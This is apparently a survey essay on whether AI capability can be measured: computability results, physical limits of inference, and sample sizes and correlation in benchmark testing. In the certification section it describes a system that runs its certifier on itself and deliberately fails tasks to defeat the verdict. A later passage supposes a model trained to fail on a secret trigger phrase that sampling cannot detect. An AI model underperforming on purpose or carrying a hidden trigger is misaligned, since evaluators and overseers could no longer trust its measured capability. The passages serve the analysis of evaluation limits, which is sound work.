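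Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, so the general problem would arise even for a single machine. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but the programs people choose to carry out are far from arbitrary. CSER doesn't claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict, since a complicated program can have unintended consequences even if it is decidable.

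An example from the original paper now supports CSER's argument. To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to Turing machines with only five working states. The longest known run that ended took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the record was the maximum. It had no general method for the halting problem, but didn't need one because the list of machines was finite.

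Likewise, for any finite list of AI systems, some table gives the correct verdict on each system, and a program that looks up verdicts in that table makes no mistakes. Nobody may know how to fill in the table, but the problem is still decidable, because undecidability can arise only when a single procedure has to cover infinitely many cases. CSER's reply therefore holds for evaluating actual systems, but not for matching a metric to capability across all possible systems, which requires a verdict on every program.

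### Slow programs

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem may not apply to intelligence. He calls any set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to traits that are non-trivial and semantic.

Fox doubts that intelligence is semantic, because speed seems to matter. He suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however impressive the answers. He conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded, meaning that all intelligent machines run within a single computable time limit, which may grow with the length of the input. Adding enough pointless delays to an intelligent machine would push it past the limit without changing the function it computes.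 So if the conjecture is true, two machines can give identical answers although only one is intelligent, which makes intelligence syntactic.

Fox concludes that Rice's theorem alone does not prove it impossible to decide which machines are intelligent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who applies Rice's theorem to an AI's goal must first show that the theorem's conditions hold for that goal.

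But a syntactic trait can still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and halts on every input". This trait is syntactic because adding an unused state can change whether a machine has it. A program that decided it could also decide whether any given machine halts on every input, by first adding an unused state if the number of states was odd. No program can decide that, so the trait is undecidable. Fox therefore leaves open whether intelligence is decidable.

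He also offers a theorem that some syntactic traits are undecidable, but it cannot apply to a time-bounded trait. The theorem requires at least one function for which every program that computes it has the trait, and some of those programs will be too slow to meet the time limit. Systems with limited time therefore need a different argument.

### Majumdar's theorem on certification

Rice's theorem is also the basis for Majumdar's claim that no certifier, meaning a program that reads a system's description and answers yes or no, can identify AGI without error even when the tasks and the budget are fixed. This is Theorem 7.1, and its proof has three steps:

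1. Whether a system is AGI depends only on how it performs on the tasks, so the property is semantic.
2. Some systems are AGI and others are not, which Majumdar assumes, so the property is non-trivial.
3. Rice's theorem therefore makes the property undecidable.

The third step fails because Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's certifier only has to judge systems that respect the budget. Suppose the budget allows a million steps per task. If P halts after two million steps or never halts, the wrapper W runs out of budget before it answers anything. A verdict on W can therefore reveal at most whether P halts within about a million steps, which we could find out by running P for that long.

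The theorem's conclusion is false when the budget is a fixed set of numbers that applies to every task. A system limited to a million steps can read at most a million symbols and write at most a million, so it can behave in only finitely many ways. A certifier could run the system on every possible sequence of inputs and record everything it does. By Majumdar's first step, two systems with the same record must get the same verdict, so a certifier that looked up each record in a finite table of correct verdicts would never be wrong. Random choices don't change this, because the system has time for only finitely many of them, and a limited number of replies from outside tools can be treated as further inputs.

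This table would be absurdly large, and the argument gives no method for filling it in. It proves only that an infallible certifier exists, but that contradicts the theorem.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to whether AI systems meet a stated goal. A neural network with a fixed input of L bits performs a fixed amount of computation, so an examiner could check all 2^L inputs. Language models might in principle produce text forever, but developers stop them after a set number of steps. Putting a model in an open-ended loop, as in AI agents, can remove the guarantee that it halts, but a global step counter restores that guarantee. Melo and colleagues stress that "decidable" does not mean feasible. Even 1,000 bits of input would give about 10^301 cases.

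A weaker version of Majumdar's claim does hold. Earlier in the paper, Majumdar says that the certifier should work within the same budget as the systems it judges, although Theorem 7.1 covers certifiers of any size. If a certifier needed only a small part of that budget, someone could build a system that runs the certifier on its own code, fails every task if the answer is yes, and behaves like an AGI if the answer is no. The certifier would be wrong about that system whichever answer it gave.

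*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a candidate like this for automated checks on AI systems that propose changes to themselves. The candidate runs the check on itself, and is good if the check rejects it and bad if the check accepts it. The paper also explains that a time limit defeats this trick, because the candidate can't finish running a check that takes longer than the candidate is allowed to run. An evaluator who wants exact verdicts therefore needs more computing power than the systems being tested, and a system can't count on certifying itself with the resources it uses for everything else.

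### Simulation to within a margin

The lookup table serves as a proof but is useless as a test. A more direct procedure works if a computer can simulate the tasks, even when the list of tasks is infinite and later tasks have larger budgets.

Suppose that the tasks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that a program can calculate their weights, which add up to 1. Suppose also that a computer can simulate the system on each task, stop it when the budget for that task runs out, and mark the result as a pass or a fail. Let r be the system's true success rate, meaning the total weight of all the tasks it would pass. We can estimate r as follows:

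1. Choose a tolerance e, such as 0.01.
2. Go down the list until the weights of the tasks so far add up to at least 1 − e. This takes a finite number of tasks, because all the weights together add up to 1.
3. Simulate the system on each of those tasks, and let s be the total weight of the ones it passes.

The remaining tasks weigh at most e. If the system would fail all of them, r equals s. If it would pass all of them, r is at most s + e. So in every case

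s ≤ r ≤ s + e

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a pass mark of 0.9. The first seven tasks cover 99.2% of the weight, which is enough for a tolerance of 0.01. The table gives the results for three systems.

| Tasks failed among the first seven | s | s + e | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 4 | 0.930 | 0.940 | Above the pass mark |
| Task 3 | 0.867 | 0.877 | Below the pass mark |
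| Tasks 4 and 5 | 0.898 | 0.908 | Undecided |

For the third system, the evaluator can reduce e to 0.001, which requires three more tasks. If the system passes all three, s rises to 0.905 and the system is above the pass mark.

Repeatedly reducing the tolerance e settles every case in which the success rate r differs from the pass mark. If they differ by 0.0003, any e smaller than 0.0003 is enough. The evaluator can go on reducing e forever only if r exactly equals the pass mark.

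These exceptions are enough to make an infallible procedure impossible. Suppose the weights are the same and the pass mark is 3/4. For any program P, we can build a system that always fails task 2, which has a weight of 1/4. On every other task n, the system runs P for n steps, then solves the task if P has not halted and deliberately fails if it has. The budget for task n only has to allow for n steps of P and the work of solving the task.

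If P never halts, the system passes everything except task 2, so its success rate is exactly 3/4 and it qualifies. If P halts at step 5, the system passes only tasks 1, 3 and 4, so its success rate is 11/16 and it doesn't qualify. The rate falls below 3/4 no matter when P halts. A procedure that always gave the right verdict would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to judge systems that keep within a time limit. This answers the question Fox left open, for definitions of this form. Exact verdicts are undecidable, but only because of systems whose success rate exactly equals the threshold.

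A test avoids the problem if it allows a third result, "too close to call". It simulates tasks once, with a single value of e. It accepts the system if s is at or above the pass mark, rejects it if s + e is below, and otherwise reports that r is within e of the pass mark. The test always stops and never gives a wrong answer.

The assumptions exclude some cases. Legg and Hutter's weights violate the first, because K is incomputable. A task such as running a laboratory for a year is hard to simulate, and a scoring rule could be undecidable if the task were to say whether arbitrary programs halt. If a task involves a finite number of coin tosses, the computer can still calculate the system's average performance exactly by going through every outcome. Moser and colleagues list comparable conditions for interactive tasks. The exact expected score is computable if there are finitely many actions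 and observations, a program can calculate the probabilities and rewards as fractions, the number of rounds is fixed, and computation at each step is capped. Without such conditions, they note, exact comparison may be undecidable, leaving only approximate or one-sided guarantees.

The number of simulations may also be enormous. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 took only seven tasks because the first few carried nearly all the weight. With a trillion equally weighted tasks, the same tolerance would take 990 billion simulations.

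The simulation must use the same budget as the capability it is supposed to measure. Moser and colleagues illustrate this with a series of program updates. With 20 tasks, the first program can solve all of them, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program quick at one more task and unable to do another. After ten updates, it scores 10 but can solve only those 10 tasks, however long it is given. The timed score rises with every update, while the number of tasks the program can eventually solve falls. The test is perfectly accurate about what the programs can do within the limit, but it ranks them in reverse order of what they can do with more time.

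### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability remains a problem even for finite machines. The paper is about proving that an AGI is safe, but its argument would apply equally to proving that a system is generally intelligent. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

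The theorem follows from the halting problem. A finite table with one row for each step can record the entire run of a program P if and only if P halts. A method for checking statements against all finite tables could test the statement "this table does not record a complete run of P", and so determine whether P ever halts, which no program can do for every P. Checking one table is easy, but there are infinitely many and no size at which it is safe to stop.

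Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues. Exhaustive search can verify a system on one fixed machine, but verifying it for all possible finite hardware is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs a guarantee that covers all such hardware, because it may modify itself and end up in a configuration nobody has checked.

This is a good reply to the claim that a system will behave well on every computer of any size. It does not repair Majumdar's theorem, which concerns a stated budget. A budget limits the evaluator's question to machines of a known size, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the question is then decidable. Self-modification does not change this. If a system rewrites its own code during a task, the rewriting uses part of the budget and a simulation will reproduce it. If it rewrites itself after the test, the result is a new system that needs a new test.

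The paper's other result about finite machines poses a more serious practical problem. Even for one fixed machine, checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most researchers believe that none exists. Chess illustrates the difficulty. Every position has a correct evaluation, but there are about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine. Gumbau Mezquita notes that PSPACE-hardness describes the worst case and that some specifications are easier to check.

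### Gödel and Tarski

Two older theorems from logic often appear in these arguments. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list them, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Both theorems concern limits on what a system can prove or define about itself, so they seem relevant to a machine that tries to certify its own intelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

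Majumdar's Proposition 7.1 states that no sound formal theory contains a formula that the theory can prove for exactly those systems that are AGI. To prove this, Majumdar assumes that such a formula exists and describes a search through all the theory's proofs for one that a given system is AGI or one that it isn't. Majumdar argues that this search would decide which systems are AGI, which Theorem 7.1 rules out. The proposition fails wherever Theorem 7.1 fails, so it adds no independent support.

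The proof also has a gap, because the assumption guarantees a proof for every system that is AGI but doesn't guarantee a proof that a system isn't AGI when it isn't, so the search might never end. The same reasoning gives a false result for the halting problem. Ordinary arithmetic can prove "P halts" for exactly those programs that halt, because a record of the finished run is a proof. Majumdar's reasoning would imply that arithmetic can't do this, since halting is undecidable.

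Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem more carefully, to argue that any formal framework strong enough to reason about an AGI will leave some true safety properties unprovable. This is correct, but it leaves open which properties those are. Unless the system is exactly on the pass mark, the simulation procedure's verdict is provable, because it rests on a finite number of finite runs, each of which can be verified step by step in arithmetic. Tarski's theorem is even less relevant. It concerns a single definition of truth for all statements of arithmetic, while an evaluator needs only to establish that a system's success rate is above a certain number.

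### Exact rankings and approximate ones

An order match requires comparing systems with each other, not just with a pass mark. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the second is strictly better than the first. Their proof uses a simple score, 1 if the program halts with the output 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, but it extends to any score that depends only on what programs compute and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. They acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It rules out a computable metric with an order match over all programs when time is unlimited, because a program could use such a metric to compare any two programs by their scores.

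Allowing occasional mistakes doesn't help if the metric must be reliable for every pair of programs. Moser and colleagues consider a test that tosses coins and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds for any two programs. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be correct, so such a test is impossible too. This does not rule out a test that is right about most pairs but unreliable on a few.

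One-sided tests are also possible. A test that approves a new program only with a valid proof of improvement will never approve a bad one, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

With budgets and computable weights, the simulation procedure can also rank systems. The evaluator runs both systems on the same tasks, which cover all but e of the weight, and adds up the weight of the tasks each system passes. If the totals differ by more than e, the system with the higher total is better, because the remaining tasks can't make up the difference. The totals always differ by more than e when the systems' true success rates differ by more than 2e. But if two systems have equal rates over an infinite list of tasks, the evaluator may never be able to confirm the tie.

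Computability therefore rules out an exact order match or threshold match across all possible programs if the tasks or running times have no upper limit. It allows both with any margin greater than zero, as long as a computer can simulate the tasks. It doesn't limit correlation among existing systems, because they form a finite list.

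## What physics limits and what it does not

The simulation procedure can use any finite amount of computing power. Real evaluators have to run their tests on physical machines, and several writers have suggested that physics restricts measurement more than mathematics does. Some of their arguments rest on results that apply to AI systems. Others compare testing an AI system to measuring a quantum particle, though those who do usually admit it is only an analogy.

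### Counting prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically three or four characters long. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the vocabulary of a typical model at about 100,000 tokens. There are therefore 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words).

Nobody could ever try them all. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary logical operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. His calculation goes roughly as follows:

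1. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds.
2. The matter in the observable universe has an energy of about 10^68 joules, which allows about 10^102 operations per second.
3. The universe is more than 10^10 years old, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds, so the total is around 10^120 operations.

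If a computer made from all that matter had spent one operation on each prompt, by now it could have finished only the prompts of up to 24 tokens, or about 18 words. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that generating one token takes around 10^12 operations, which lowers the limit to 21 tokens. Lloyd's figure is rough, but even if it were off by a factor of a trillion, the limit would change by only two or three tokens. An infallible lookup table covering every possible input is therefore physically impossible for any realistic model, although it exists mathematically.

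Evaluators can still test a sample. There are 810 billion ways to add two six-digit numbers, but an examiner can estimate how often a student adds correctly by picking sums at random. The likely error in that estimate depends on how many sums the student attempts, and hardly at all on how many exist. The same is true of prompts. Evaluators can sometimes also reason from how a system works. Engineers can prove that a circuit adds correctly without testing it on every pair of numbers, although large neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way.

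The count does rule out certainty about every prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model to fail whenever a prompt contains a secret 20-token phrase. A billion random prompts would almost certainly all miss it. Unless the task distribution gave the phrase unusual weight, the flaw would barely change the model's average performance. It would still make the model very slightly less capable than an otherwise identical one, and sampling could not reveal which was better. So if evaluators can learn about systems only by prompting them, they can't achieve an exact order match, but they can still rank systems that differ by a reasonable margin, with a small chance of error.

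### Evaluators inside the world they measure

An evaluator belongs to the same physical world as the system under test. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that this alone limits what anyone can know for certain. His results apply to anything that observes, predicts or remembers, including people, instruments and computers. He calls these inference devices.

Formally, an inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, of the complete history of the universe, u. X(u) is the device's setup, which includes the question it has to answer. Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. Let Γ(u) be some quantity of interest, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees the following:

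Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ, in every possible history where X(u) = x

For example, a forecaster infers the state of the noon sky if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "will it be clear?"

Wolpert proved that for every device there is at least one yes-or-no quantity that it does not infer. His short proof in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) takes the device's own answer as the quantity. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. Turing's argument about the halting problem uses the same trick.

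The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic, and consider every state the universe could be in at eleven o'clock with the device answering yes. The laws determine what each of these states becomes by noon. Before eleven, we ask the device whether the universe will be outside this set of noon states. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the device answers yes and outside it if the device answers no.

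More computing power doesn't help here, although it stops a system from defeating a test by running the test on itself. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, had already proved similar limits for infinitely fast computers, even ones that receive the correct answer as part of their input. A second evaluator can't remove the problem either, because the two together form another device with its own blind spot.

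Wolpert also proved a theorem that bears more directly on testing, which is that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one is possible alongside every setup of the other, so neither controls which question the other has to answer. Suppose an evaluator has to say whether an AI system is answering yes, while the system has to say whether the evaluator is answering no. If the evaluator answers yes and is correct, the system is answering yes. If the system is also correct, the evaluator is answering no, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if the evaluator answers no, so at least one of them must be wrong.

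An evaluator therefore can't guarantee that a forecast will be correct if the system can reliably work out the forecast and do the opposite. This could matter if evaluators announced a system's score before the test, but it matters less in ordinary testing, where they mark the answers afterwards and the system doesn't need to know its mark. The theorem allows the evaluator to infer the system's answers as long as the system can't also infer the evaluator's.

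These results also don't prevent anyone from measuring one particular system. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, there is some device that infers it. One such quantity is whether a given system would pass more than 90% of a stated list of tasks. This is only weak reassurance, because Wolpert doesn't explain how to build the device, and his definition counts even an accidental right answer as inference. But his impossibility result rules out only a device that can answer every question about its universe. He writes that such limits are unavoidable but that "often they are not relevant", since people usually care about a narrower set of questions. A metric meant for all possible systems is more exposed to these limits, because some of those systems could base their behaviour on the metric's result.

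### Heisenberg's uncertainty principle

Wolpert describes his first theorem as a sort of uncertainty principle that doesn't involve quantum mechanics. The real uncertainty principle, which Werner Heisenberg introduced in 1927, concerns pairs of physical quantities such as a particle's position and momentum:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the spread in the particle's position and Δp is the spread in its momentum. The narrower one is, the wider the other has to be. Because ħ is small, the limit is negligible for everyday objects. For a one-microgram speck of dust whose position is definite to within a nanometre, the minimum spread in speed is about 5 × 10^−17 metres per second.

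The observer effect is the idea that measuring something can disturb it. In Heisenberg's example, a gamma ray reveals where a particle is but changes its momentum. *The Observer Effect in Computer Networks* (2024) distinguishes this effect from the uncertainty principle because the principle holds even when nobody measures the particle.

Neither principle puts a useful limit on the accuracy of a benchmark. No known law prevents capability and score from both being known precisely, as one does for position and momentum. A digital model is a list of numbers, and reading them doesn't change them. Evaluators can copy the model exactly, test the copy, and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like. This is impossible with a particle in an unknown quantum state, because no procedure can copy such a state exactly.

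*Measuring the Machine* (2026) likens prompting a language model to measuring an indeterminate system, partly because the same model can give materially different outputs, but adds that AI is not literally quantum. The randomness arises when software draws the next token using probabilities the model calculates for every possible token. Someone with full access to the model can read these probabilities without drawing a token. They can also fix the random numbers to repeat the same draw, though small differences in how hardware does the arithmetic can change the result. A score also depends on how evaluators prompt the model, but they can measure this effect by varying the prompts.

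Others who invoke Heisenberg are also careful. Litowitz and colleagues compare the uncertainty principle with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, but they say this is only an analogy. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, mentions Heisenberg alongside theorems about why language models make things up. He offers such parallels to orient readers and cautions that his own results don't follow from the famous ones.

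### Tests that change the system

A test can disturb an AI system in a more literal way if the system keeps memories. Evaluators often reset a system after each task so that one task can't affect the next. *No Reset* (2026) removed these resets from two benchmarks, GAIA2 for general-purpose assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, but kept the same tasks and graders. Some models became less accurate, and every model allocated its effort differently, even when its average accuracy held steady. The systems saved time by reusing scripts and earlier knowledge, but they also carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks.

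The system's surroundings can change too. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, the assistant's memory and the state of its applications carry over between sessions. Something wrongly deleted in one session may be missing when the assistant needs it in a later one, and the benchmark counts that later failure in the result.

When a system keeps its memory between tasks, their order becomes part of the test. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gave a system 500 software tasks in one fixed order and let it keep its memory throughout. The researchers identified 66 pairs of tasks in which experience with one might help with the other, and put the potentially helpful task first in 55 of them. A different order could have produced a different score. Because 500 tasks can be arranged in about 10^1134 orders, evaluators can sample some orders but cannot try them all,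 just as they cannot try every prompt.

Copying solves much of this problem. Evaluators can save the system's memory before the test, give each copy the tasks in a different order, and average the results. This measures the system as it was when they saved it. If they want to know how well it will work after a year in an office, they have to specify what happens during that year. Some things can't be copied, such as a person who has already answered the system's questions or a laboratory sample that the system has used up. Then the test alters what it measures, but the size of the effect depends on the test, and no physical constant sets a minimum.

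### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the much broader claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. If they are right, a threshold match for AGI is easy, because a metric that rejected every machine would never be wrong. But their argument also bears on whether we can use a test score to predict how a system will perform later.

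Landgrebe and Smith start from the idea that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving, depend on their context and never settle into a stable range of behaviour. Computers can only run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build adequate models of such systems.

The formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average amount of money across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so someone who starts with $100 and wins exactly half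 of 100 rounds ends up with about 52 cents.

The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that the training data, the test and later real-world cases all come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, so an excellent test result guarantees nothing about future performance. Their warning is fair, because a metric may correctly rank systems on a stated task distribution and still mislead people whose tasks have changed.

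However, a system without a guarantee won't necessarily fail. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can calculate how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that those systems lack the recurring patterns a useful model would need.

A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view appeals to the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the physical version in 1985, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If this is true, and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. They answer that Deutsch's principle is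 only a conjecture. Even if it holds, a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the equations governing them, which nobody can obtain.

Evaluators can simulate an AI system without relying on the physical thesis, because the system is already a program running on a computer. The thesis matters only for tasks that involve the physical world, because the simulation procedure also needs a computable model of the tasks.

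Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He accepts for the sake of argument that current mathematics cannot fully model complex systems, but points out that this doesn't show that future mathematics couldn't. To show that, Landgrebe and Smith would need an impossibility proof like Turing's, which they don't give. They argue instead that success would take a bigger breakthrough than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such a breakthrough. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said something similar.

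Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a perfect model of the brain. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within that range. A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without a mathematical proof that it will never crash. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith now come close to accepting his main point. In their 2026 paper, they say that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they claim, the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. Later discoveries could overturn that practical claim, yet Landgrebe and Smith still describe their book's thesis as mathematical.

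The 2026 paper also criticizes the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because those solutions had been in their training data. Faulty tests lower a model's score, while leaked solutions raise it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove that the capability is missing.

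They do make the testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. There are 10^120 possible sequences of 24 tokens, while the training data contains only trillions of tokens, so almost any original paragraph a user types includes sequences absent from that data.

A more reasonable version of the prediction is that machines will fail at new kinds of problems. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 count against this. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these environments are still far simpler than the open world. That may be true, but it is a claim about how far current systems' abilities extend, which evaluators can investigate with harder and more varied tasks.

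## What a finite test can show

Evaluators can set only a finite number of tasks, however hard and varied they are. A score describes a system's capability only if performance on those tasks is a good guide to performance on all the others.

This inference is simplest when evaluators draw each task independently, with probabilities that match the weights in the task distribution. Suppose a system would succeed on a share r of all tasks by weight. In about 95% of tests with n tasks, its score will be within roughly this distance of r:

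2 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

A system that succeeds on 80% of all tasks will usually score within 8 points of 80% on a test of 100 tasks, within 2.5 points on 1,000 tasks, and within 0.8 points on 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

### Perfect scores and rare failures

The formula is useless after a perfect score because setting r to 1 gives an error of zero, even though a system that passes 1,000 tasks may still fail sometimes. Its failures are probably rare, and we can calculate how rare.

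If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 1,000 tasks in a row is about 1 in 23,000, as *SignalCount* (2026) calculates for the equivalent problem of finding rare records in a database. A rate of 1% is therefore hard to believe after a perfect score. By convention, the upper bound is the rate at which a perfect score would still have a 5% chance:

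(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The system's failure rate is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that evaluators who always use this method will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. A quick approximation of the bound, called the rule of three, is 3 divided by the number of tasks.

| Tasks passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
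|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of tasks needed for a chosen bound ε as log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), which is about three million when ε is one in a million. Statisticians have long known such bounds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1934 and a 1993 paper on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

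Very small failure rates matter because people use AI systems so often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make improbable events eventually certain. A system that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail about a thousand times a day.

Tests of this size are possible when a computer can generate and mark the tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used templates to produce up to a million versions of school mathematics problems. On one template, two models failed 0.0254% and 0.0614% of the time, a difference that an ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss. On some other templates, a million attempts produced no failures, which gave an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate. This bound is higher than the one in the table because it uses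 a stricter confidence level.

The researchers reduced the number of tests needed with importance sampling, which more often selects the problems where failure is most likely and then gives each of them less weight in the result. The method helps more when failures are concentrated among certain problems and evaluators have some idea which ones.

### Unrepresentative and related tasks

These calculations apply only to tasks that the evaluators could have drawn. Suppose a benchmark represents 90% of what people will ask a system to do, and the system passes 1,000 tasks without a failure. Its failure rate on that 90% is probably below 0.3%, but it could fail everything in the remaining 10%. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is therefore just over 10%, and a million more tasks from the same benchmark would hardly lower it. Burden discusses this as a problem of external validity, the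 extent to which a result holds outside the test conditions.

Burden also points out that the number of tests needed to cover a space of tasks grows exponentially with the number of ways the tasks vary. If they vary in ten respects, such as language, length and subject, and each has five settings, there are nearly ten million combinations. As with prompts, a sample can miss a weakness in any combination it leaves out.

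The calculations also assume that tasks are independent. Jo and Wilson (2026) observe in *Position* that a benchmark's questions usually all come from the same people or process, so they are similar in style and structure. A system that does well on one question is therefore more likely to do well on the others.

Suppose 1,000 questions come from 50 templates, with 20 questions each. If a system always passes or fails all the questions from a template together, the test contains only 50 independent results, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 6% instead of 0.3%. With a weaker correlation ρ between questions from the same template, the effective number of questions is

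n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total and m is the number per template. When ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 questions are worth about 95 independent ones, and the margin of error around a score of 80% grows from 2.5 points to about 8.

A similar problem arises when all the tests use the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and turns its outputs into actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how this affects rankings on 22 benchmarks for AI agents. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in score come entirely from lasting differences between models. For one benchmark, their formula is

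reliability = M / (M + I/n + S/k + R/(nk))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. I is the variance due to particular models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses n tasks and k scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks I/n and R/(nk) but leaves S/k unchanged. If S equals M and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Reliability was already 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

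Adding more benchmarks improved reliability more than adding more tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues caution that reliable results on new tasks of the same kind don't show that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

### Questions seen in training

A test also overstates capability when its questions and answers were in the system's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen even if developers don't deliberately train for the test, because they train models on large collections of internet text and many benchmarks are online. Contamination probably affected SWE-bench Verified, for instance.

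Suppose a system can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark. Its expected score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

A system that can solve 70% of new problems and has memorised nothing will score about 70%, and can rank below a weaker system that has memorised leaked questions. A longer benchmark from the same source won't correct the ranking if the same share of it has leaked. Contamination also weakens the evidence from a perfect score. If 500 of the 1,000 questions were in the training data, only the other 500 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. Evaluators usually can't make this correction because they don't know which questions the system has seen.

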